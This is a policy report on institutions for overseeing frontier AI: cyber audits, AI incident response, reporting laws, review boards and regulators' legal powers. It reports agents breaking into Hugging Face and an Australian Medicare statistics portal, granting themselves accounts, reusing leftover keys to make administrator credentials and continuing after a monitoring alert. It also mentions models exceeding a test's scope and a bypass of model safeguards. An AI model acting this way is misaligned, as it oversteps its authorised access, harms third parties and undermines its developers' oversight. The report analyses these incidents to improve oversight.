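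Until 2023, British government departments assessed their own cyber security without independent checks. From those self-assessments, the Cabinet Office estimated in 2022 that a quarter of government organisations met its minimum standards. In April 2023 it introduced GovAssure, under which a department describes its essential services, chooses which critical systems to assess, and rates each one against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. An independent reviewer examines the evidence, and the department then agrees an improvement plan with the centre of government. GovAssure is an audit rather than a red-team exercise, because it doesn't involve simulated attacks.

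The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) reports that 35 organisations assessed 72 systems in the first year, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found widespread weaknesses in basic controls, such as knowing what equipment a department has, monitoring it and planning for an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high. The National Audit Office notes that departments had mostly overrated themselves, and that the least mature tended to do so most. An AI developer's rating of its own security also deserves suspicion until someone has checked the evidence.

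The 58 systems were a small and selective sample. Departments chose which systems to put forward, and most departments assessed between one and three. Nobody knew how many critical systems the government had. GovAssure also left out legacy systems (old technology still in use) because many of its recommended controls could not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 as high risk, and 120 had no fully funded repair plan. The oldest systems were probably the least secure, so the results may well have made the government's security look better than it was.

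Repairs followed slowly. Departments had agreed their improvement plans by August 2024, but by November the Cabinet Office had not asked for a progress report. Until the 2025 spending review ended, departments also could not say whether they would have enough money for the work.

In December 2025 the minister responsible said GovAssure was entering its third year, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025). A month later, the UK Government admitted in its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) that it would not keep its promise to make the public sector resilient to known attacks by 2030. The plan called the risk critically high and gave a new Government Cyber Unit, inside DSIT, the job of directing departments, with more than £210 million in central investment. A letter to MPs in May 2026, reproduced by Beyond The Vote, says departments increasingly use GovAssure's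 evidence in decisions about funding repairs. This is a practical gain, because findings are harder to ignore when there is money to act on them.

Legacy systems remain the weak point. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, the action plan set no targets for repairing them, but a separate plan later in the year would. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows that DSIT did not update its data on legacy systems during 2025.

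The best evidence of faster repairs comes from a simpler service, which continuously scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of flaw. The UK Government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires government organisations to allow the scans. When the service finds a flaw, it alerts the body responsible, explains how to fix it and tracks it until it is resolved. The UK Government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, from February 2026, reports that the median time to fix flaws in domain records, which direct people to the right website, fell from 50 days to eight. For other flaws it fell from 53 days to 32, so the 84% in the headline applies only to domain records. These are the government's own figures, and a median does not show how long the slowest repairs took.

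### The annual reviews of US agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires every US federal agency to have an independent review of its information security each year. The agency's inspector general usually does the review or hires an outside auditor to do it. Reviewers rate the agency's security programme on a five-level scale. An agency reaches level two by writing its policies down, level three by following them consistently and level four by measuring whether they work. Level four normally counts as effective. The Government Accountability Office reported that for 2020, inspectors general rated the programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective.

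Critics have long complained that these reviews reward agencies for paperwork. Under the 2002 version of the law, agencies had to produce long documents certifying the security of each major system. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of these documents, or about $1,400 a page. Many described systems that had changed by the time anyone read them. The department instead began scanning its computers every few days and grading each office on the results. By its own scoring, risk fell by nearly 90 per cent in a year, although GAO later noted that the scans covered only Windows computers.

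The criticism applies less to the current reviews, because an agency can no longer earn an "effective" rating with documents alone. It still partly applies, because the agency that CISA broke into was subject to these annual reviews and its defenders missed a five-month intrusion. CISA adds that regular assessments and audits rarely test routes from one organisation's network into another's, partly because of legal agreements and questions of ownership. A red team, however, can test only a few agencies, while the reviews cover all of them and can reveal a missing inventory or an unread log at little cost.

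Neither kind of work guarantees that agencies will fix the problems it finds. By May 2024, agencies had not carried out 567, or about a third, of the 1,610 public cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

### What an AI unit can learn from these programmes

Only a surprise test can measure whether anyone notices an attack. An AI unit could stage the theft of a dummy weights file without warning and time the company's response. Only a few people at the company would need to know about the test. CISA can run surprise tests on federal agencies without asking, and financial regulators can require banks to undergo them. Without a similar power, an AI unit would need the developer's consent, and the companies with the weakest security would have the most reason to refuse.

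Who pays affects how many tests take place. CISA does not charge the organisations its red team tests, so its own budget limits how many it can test. Under CBEST, the banks pay, and the state needs only enough specialists to supervise. That arrangement would suit AI developers, who can afford it, but only with the safeguards CBEST has built up. Regulators should see draft reports, and testers should have a duty to report any pressure on them. The Bank of England now also wants firms to change testers between exercises, and to explain when they do not.

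Government cybersecurity testing programmes have become less secretive over time without obvious harm. Until 2023, British regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish common weaknesses without naming firms, so any bank can check itself against the list. CISA publishes far more technical detail about a single unnamed organisation. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a careful reader could often guess which one a report described. An AI unit may have to choose between naming a developer and publishing only very general findings. For most faults, it is better to name the developer once the fault is fixed, because other developers need the details to check their own systems.

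Deadlines work best when someone checks that they are met. Agencies may have little time to fix a flaw. The one that CISA's team tested took over two weeks to patch a flaw, and a public attack exploiting it appeared in about the same time. GovAssure produced plans, but no progress reports followed for months. The scanning service gives each flaw an owner and tracks it until it is fixed. Repairs became faster, especially for flaws with a simple standard fix. An AI unit should therefore agree a deadline and a responsible person for every fault, and keep enough staff free to follow up.

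Staff shortages also weaken follow-up. The Cabinet Office's cyber directorate began in 2022 with about 32 per cent of its posts vacant. It launched GovAssure three months late, gave departments less support than planned, and never set up robust checks on how departments were carrying out the wider security strategy. In the departments, one in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. Officials blamed low pay and slow recruitment.

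In the United States, CISA ended contracts that supported its red teams in early 2025. Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester who worked under one of them, said the decision affected more than 100 people. CISA denied laying off its red team and said the work would continue. Even if CISA's account is correct, replacing experienced testers takes time, and an eight-month exercise needs people who stay throughout.

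### Where the comparison with AI fails

The flaw in the federal agency's web server had a number in a public catalogue, a known cause and a patch from the software's maker. Anyone with the same software could install the patch, and a scanner could confirm that they had. A model's harmful behaviour usually has no catalogue number, known cause or patch. It may come from many parts of the training data and from the way later training rewarded the model, with no single faulty line to correct. More training can make the behaviour rarer in tests without removing it, and may also change other behaviour. A retest then gives a new failure rate rather than confirmation that the flaw is fixed.

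Fixes also spread less easily among AI models than in conventional software. When a software maker fixes a flaw, thousands of customers get the same patch. If two developers' models share a weakness, each developer will probably have to find its own fix, and a fix that works on this year's model may fail on the next.

Another difference is that AI models change faster than a bank's main systems, which change slowly enough for a test every three years to be useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was new in the spring of 2026, and by December UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so a CBEST-style exercise of nine to 12 months would have produced findings on a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Testers of AI models also have less threat intelligence to work from, because some of the worst things a model might do have never happened, whereas testers of banks can imitate decades of recorded attacks.

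Many network weaknesses, like many AI faults, can't be fixed with a software patch, such as when a helpdesk doesn't check who is calling or administrators don't talk to the security team. But some AI faults are ordinary software flaws that a developer can patch quickly, like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

Lessons from cybersecurity testing therefore apply best to the developer's organisation and the software around the model. A unit can set a date for repairing faults in these areas and check the result, much as a bank supervisor would. If the fault is in the model's own behaviour, the developer may be unable to fix it completely by any deadline. The unit can still set a deadline for limiting the damage, by requiring the developer to remove a tool, narrow the model's permissions, add monitoring or withdraw the model until new tests show an acceptable failure rate.

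## What would a unit do when an AI system attacks or is attacked?

Responding to an AI incident takes seven steps: detecting the attack, reporting it, assessing how serious it is, containing it, warning others at risk, investigating the cause and publishing the lessons. Cybersecurity agencies have followed much the same sequence for decades. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, though the public didn't learn of the second break-in until September. In both cases, most of the delay was in detection and reporting within OpenAI.

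### Detection

Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American. The company could see an automated attacker taking many thousands of small actions from short-lived computing environments, but it could not tell which model was behind them.

OpenAI had the missing information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first activity leading to the breach to May. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. By 4 July the agents had given themselves a permanent account. When the service they had broken into failed that day, OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and told the software company JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the main attack began the next day.

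No Australian government system raised an alarm when an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, local time, the agent was researching medical spending and broke into the portal because it had failed to get non-public data from one health agency. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs. Auditors had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

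A unit could connect victims with developers, though it cannot watch every network. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, a unit could have asked every developer running hacking tests to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. A request from a unit might have saved three or four days. An audit before the incident could have saved more time by checking whether a monitoring alert stops a run.

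### Who has to report, and when

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report serious incidents. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. The EU has its own reporting requirement, and two bills in Congress take opposite approaches.

| Law or bill | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
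|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after access to weights or loss of control; a catastrophic risk that comes about; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from January 2027 |
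| Illinois, SB 315 | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Signed July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
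| AI Incident Reporting Act (US House) | Evading oversight, resisting shutdown, stolen weights, dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act (US Senate) | Any event that materially raises a safety or security risk | None; voluntary | NIST, working with CISA | Proposed 2026 |

The state laws set a high threshold for reporting incidents. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception counts when a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, but California also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer can therefore lose control of an agent that breaks into another company's systems and still not have to report it to the state.

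The House bill, from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a much lower threshold. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a developer would have seven days to report from when it knew, or reasonably believed, that reportable activity had occurred, and could face penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. If the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI reason to believe that its agents were evading oversight, a report would have been due on 4 July, four days before the main attack. That is the strongest argument for counting near misses as incidents. But developers would also file many reports about odd behaviour in tests, and somebody would have to read them.

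Deadlines alone would have helped more in the Australian case. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already documented. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it was validating the facts. A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, and even California's 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August. But those reports would have gone to officials in New York or California, not to Services Australia. A reporting law also needs to require that the company tell the victim, or that a unit pass the report to its foreign counterpart the same day.

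Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, relies on voluntary reporting. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could submit incidents in confidence, and NIST would enter suitable ones in a public database with their causes but without the names of those affected. This would collect evidence from victims and researchers, whom Moran's bill does not cover, but it would do little about a developer that prefers to stay silent. The two bills would work better together than either alone.

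Australia may end up with the strictest rule. Its government accepted a recommendation to consider requiring that misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents be reported within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also promised a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models. Legislation should follow in 2027.

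### Triage

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They handled it as they would any reported software flaw and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

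OpenAI used a poor channel to report that its own agent had broken into a government server, and the agency was slow to see that the message described more than a flaw. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good, tested procedures for malicious hacking, but that these did not suit this kind of novel incident. Officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how new the case was.

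A unit would add a staffed contact point that every developer knows, and people who know to ask first whether the agent is still running, whether its developer can stop it, which model it was, and where else that model has been working. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) shows why the last question matters. Almost two weeks after the email, Albanese could say only that three other government sites "may be impacted". If somebody has attacked the model itself, the unit would first need to find out whether they copied the weights.

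### Containment

The victim can shut out an attacking agent, but only the developer can stop it at its source. OpenAI put its first containment measures in place on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

Stopping the agent may not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run in which another internal model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI's three-day pause in early July also failed to prevent the larger attack. Before testing resumed, a unit's engineer could have asked whether OpenAI understood how the agents had got in, which credentials they had accessed and whether all of those credentials had been disabled. The developer's staff know the system better than the unit's engineer would, but they also want the test to restart.

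Under a voluntary agreement, the unit could only advise a longer pause. It would need legal powers to order one, or to order a company to withdraw a model. Financial regulators are considering automatic measures. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said the options include circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused serious disruption. These would limit the damage even if nobody yet knew which model was responsible.

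### Warning others

National cybersecurity agencies already do this work, and it is growing fast. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

The hard part is deciding when to warn the public. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker in private and stay quiet until a fix is ready, because attackers could also use a public warning to find the flaw.

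If word of a flaw leaks early, operators may have very little time to respond, since a partial description can be enough for a capable model to search for the rest. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports that the security agencies of five allied countries say AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

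A unit would help mainly because it knows in advance what models can find. It could tell the cyber agency when a new model makes a class of software much easier to attack, and help prepare a warning to issue if details leak. The warning would list what operators should switch off, but would not explain the flaw. Operators also have to be willing to act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to tolerate brief outages, more frequent patching and even the occasional bad patch.

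A weakness in a model requires a different warning. The unit would tell other developers which method worked, so they could try it on their own models. It would also tell businesses that use the affected model which tools to disconnect until the developer has a fix.

### Two proposals for a standing response team

The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, wanted a permanent team for such emergencies three years before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Recommendations* (2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team that would keep an up-to-date list of AI incidents and risks, test models, recommend fixes and coordinate responses across commercial, government and military networks. The team would handle open and classified work together. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor, supported by departments such as Defense or Energy, and a federally funded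 research centre would house the team.

The committee modelled its proposed team on the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up inside an existing research centre in the 1980s. The 1980s team had basic capabilities running within months, which is a good argument for using an existing host. But the committee also gave its proposed team staff training, research planning and the study of deepfakes and financial stability, any of which could crowd out emergency work. It did not say how the team would get information from a developer that refused to share it.

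In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers put more weight on preparation than on a new team. They argue that a badly handled incident could alarm the public enough to set American AI back by years, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. They want CISA to update its response playbooks with AI companies' help, AI developers to join a planned information-sharing centre, and officials to rehearse responses with industry.

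In June 2024 CISA ran an exercise on AI security incidents with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and observers from four allied countries attended. That exercise and a second one in September informed a guide to sharing information about such incidents. Exercises like these address what went wrong in Canberra, where the notice arrived but the people who needed it did not know about it. They would not have caught the ignored alert at OpenAI. A response team depends on what developers tell it, so the American proposals also need to require developers to report.

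### Investigation

Developers mostly investigate themselves. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack is detailed and includes warning signs that embarrass the company. But the company's early statements about the scope of the problem were soon out of date. On 28 July it said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). About two weeks later, its own staff had documented the Medicare breach. The technical report came out in late August, but the public learned of the Medicare breach only when Albanese announced it on 23 September.

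OpenAI deserves credit for searching its old records, since nobody else could have found the Medicare breach that way. But an outside investigator with the same records would have been free to say in August that the problem went beyond one experiment.

Australia's review was more independent of OpenAI than of the government. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the bodies that took part alongside the prime minister's department, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose own systems had missed the intrusion. The review still criticised the government's procedures, but it might have been harder on particular agencies if they had only given evidence.

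### Two models for learning from failure

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with major accidents in other forms of transport. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so it can conclude that the regulator made a mistake. It can compel testimony and documents. Manufacturers and airlines help it gather the facts but take no part in deciding the probable cause. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information. It cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

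The Cyber Safety Review Board had few of these advantages. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it had up to 20 part-time members from federal agencies and from companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. Its best work was on a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers read US government email through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had published a wrong explanation of the cause. In its April 2024 report, the board called the company's security culture "inadequate" and blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors.

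According to Egan and colleagues, the board completed only three major investigations. During another, into Chinese intrusions at telecoms companies, firms became reluctant to share information and the board had no power to compel them. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members before they had finished that investigation. A senior Homeland Security official said the board had been "going in the wrong direction" and would return at the right time.

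| | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Part-time, from agencies and companies |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No |
| Which cases it takes | All civil aviation accidents, by law | Selected significant incidents |
| Position in 2026 | Operating | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

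Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board that would borrow from both. It would have subpoena power, full-time members, published criteria for choosing cases, and legal protection for companies that cooperate. Their plan to draw members from the private sector needs more care, because there are so few frontier developers that a member with recent industry experience may well come from the company under investigation or a direct rival. The NTSB's rule, under which companies supply facts but do not judge them, fits AI better.

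Speed is a harder problem. The Microsoft report appeared almost a year after the breach, and an AI developer would probably have replaced the model involved in an incident by then. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and the cause much later. An AI board could do the same, so that other developers still running similar tests learn how an agent escaped. A statute would make the board harder to abolish but would not fully protect it from political interference. President Trump removed one of the NTSB's members in 2025.

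### Why testers should not investigate alone

If a unit tests a model and finds nothing alarming, but the model attacks a hospital two months later, an investigator has to ask whether the unit chose the wrong scenarios, stopped too early or failed to pass on a warning. The people who ran the test have an interest in the answer. Their test may also have caused the incident, as happened in July 2026 when models went beyond the scope of a UK AISI test.

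Testing and investigating also require different relationships with developers. Testers who work under voluntary agreements depend on the developer's goodwill. Investigators have to demand records that a company would rather withhold, and then publish what they find. If the same official does both, the developer's lawyers will attend the testing meetings too.

Complete separation would be hard to staff, because few people can work out why an AI agent behaved as it did. It would also waste the testers' knowledge, since investigators may need to reproduce the behaviour in the kind of simulated network that UK AISI already builds. For a small incident, it is probably enough to use a separate team inside the unit that reports to a different manager. When the incident is serious or the unit's own work is in question, the testers can run the experiments while an outside board chooses the questions,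 holds the subpoena power and signs the report.

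## What legal powers does a unit need?

A unit needs the power to read a developer's documents and test its models whether or not the developer agrees, and someone in government needs the power to stop a model in an emergency. The European Commission has had both powers since August 2026, while UK AISI and CAISI have neither. The US government nevertheless used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

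### Seven powers, from asking to fining

| Power | What it adds | Who has it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | A channel for companies that are willing to share | Every unit |
| Demand documents | Evidence that a company would rather keep to itself | European Commission; some general US agencies, but not CAISI |
| Demand access to a model | Results that do not depend on the company's own tests | European Commission; China's internet regulator, in its assessments before launch |
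| Enter premises | A check that the documents match the buildings and machines | No AI testing unit |
| Order repairs | A duty to fix what the testers found | European Commission |
| Delay or withdraw a model | Time to fix a fault, or an end to the exposure | European Commission; China's internet regulator; US Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Fine | A price for ignoring the other six | European Commission; California's courts, at the attorney general's request, for breaches of SB 53 |

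Companies often cooperate with requests. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, without being ordered to. But a company answering a request can choose what to leave out. A power to demand documents removes that choice, and several American bodies already have one. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their AI partnerships. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt more directly with safety. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, so a unit that depends on such reports needs a statute that requires them.

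A unit also needs to run its own tests, because accurate documents can still mislead. For example, OpenAI's decoy test of GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of the attacks that UK AISI saw in its simulations.

A unit most needs the power to enter premises when it checks how well a company protects its models from theft. A company can describe a locked room and a limited network connection in a report, but an inspector has to visit to see whether the door locks and whether a second cable bypasses the limit. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't give it that power.

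An order to withdraw a model works only if the company can carry it out. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling matters because a company that can cut off one group of users or one dangerous function gives officials an option between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

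Fines, the last power in the table, can cost a company far less than a withdrawal, but they make the other powers credible, because without a penalty a company could ignore a demand for documents.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report of 24 September relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and because "they're American companies".

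Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused the September request, its second refusal in a month. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That is a long time in this work, since Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. British testers could still have used a released model as ordinary customers, but they would not have had a version with reduced safeguards, and it would have been too late to warn the developer before launch.

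The dispute is good evidence that voluntary access is fragile. A request with no legal force interrupted it, and the institute had no right to invoke in response. But Britain quickly got its access back without a statute, which is some evidence against this.

But a British law might not have prevented the interruption. If the White House had only made a request, the companies could have replied that British law gave them no choice. The law would have helped much less against an American export licence requirement, because each company would have had to break one country's law or the other's. Britain could then have kept the model off its own market, but a developer might well accept a delay in Britain to avoid a dispute with the American government. A unit's legal powers are strongest over companies based in its own country, and most of the leading developers are American.

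### The argument over a British regulator

Ten weeks before the dispute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for a dedicated regulator of AI developers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when testers identified harms. The institute's report praised UK AISI's technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

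The government has defended voluntary testing since it founded UK AISI, and its best evidence is the institute's record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective and point to the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before release. Companies may also be more open with a partner than with an official who can fine them. OpenAI, for example, was open with the institute about its biological safeguards.

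That record comes from companies that were willing to cooperate, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is about companies that are not. Oversight has had gaps even with willing companies. UK AISI, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A regulator with the power to set release conditions could have required a successful retest before the model went on sale.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised in its first King's Speech to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but UK AISI still had no power to compel access in November 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it rely less on early access by helping to build a British AI testing industry and researching how to identify and trace AI agents. This would make the institute useful in more ways, but ministers would still not know what an unreleased model can do. A narrow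 law could keep voluntary testing as the normal route and allow a legal demand for access only when a company refuses.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act sets out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models as a sequence of steps, most of which can begin with a "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and the developer.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

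Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models. A "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may prompt the Office to investigate a systemic risk. The Office first consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and then tells the developer why it wants access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Several American proposals would set a much higher bar, requiring officials to show that disaster is imminent. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

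Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or ignoring an order, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. It has to hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

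These powers have gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain to cover a model that only the company's staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The Commission would also face the same problem as Britain if the US government forbade a company to give it access.

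Four months of enforcement is not long enough to judge these powers, because a contested case would have to go through a document request, an evaluation, a hearing and perhaps a court.

### How export controls became a licensing system

Ten days after Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos and Fable because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. The models became available again on 1 July.

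Export law can apply to a model that never leaves the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. The licence requirement therefore came to cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The control was fast and had legal force, but it was badly targeted as a safety measure because a method for getting past a model's safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners. It stopped Americans from using the flawed models only because Anthropic could not tell American and foreign users apart in time.

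It also had few of the protections that normally apply to such a drastic step. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the general law on how US agencies make rules and how courts review them. The department did not have to publish a safety standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, or state in advance the conditions for restoring access to the models.

Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes how OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but after June any developer could see what might happen to a company that went ahead without it. "De facto licensing" is a fair description because companies behave as if they need approval. The government has no published test for granting that approval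 and no deadline for deciding.

A formal licensing law would probably protect developers better than this arrangement does, because they would know what they had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court.

### The bills in Congress, and Anthropic's draft

Three serious proposals in Congress would put a regulator of frontier AI in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, came out on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan both backed it, and Trahan released a revised version in November. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

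| Proposal | What triggers action | How the government stops a model | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model fails government safety standards, or poses a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release or orders an emergency halt | The developer has to meet the standards; the Secretary judges the danger |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The regulator withholds approval | The developer has to obtain approval |
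| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The Commerce Secretary suspends or restricts the model for a limited time | The Secretary, in writing and at a hearing |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | Commerce asks a federal court for an order | Commerce, to a judge who owes it no deference |

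The July text of FRONTIER sets out the emergency power in the most detail. According to its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing and then go to court. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and breaking one wilfully would be a crime.

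Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also let the Secretary aim an order at particular users, purposes or channels of access. Orders could cover development and internal use as well as public release. The November revision keeps a power to block models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

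Imminent danger is hard to prove for this kind of risk, because a tester can show that a model would help an attacker but can rarely show that somebody is about to use it. With open-weight models, the danger may become imminent only after release. If the law allows a unit to act only when danger is imminent, action on these models will often come too late, so the law needs a separate rule for irreversible releases.

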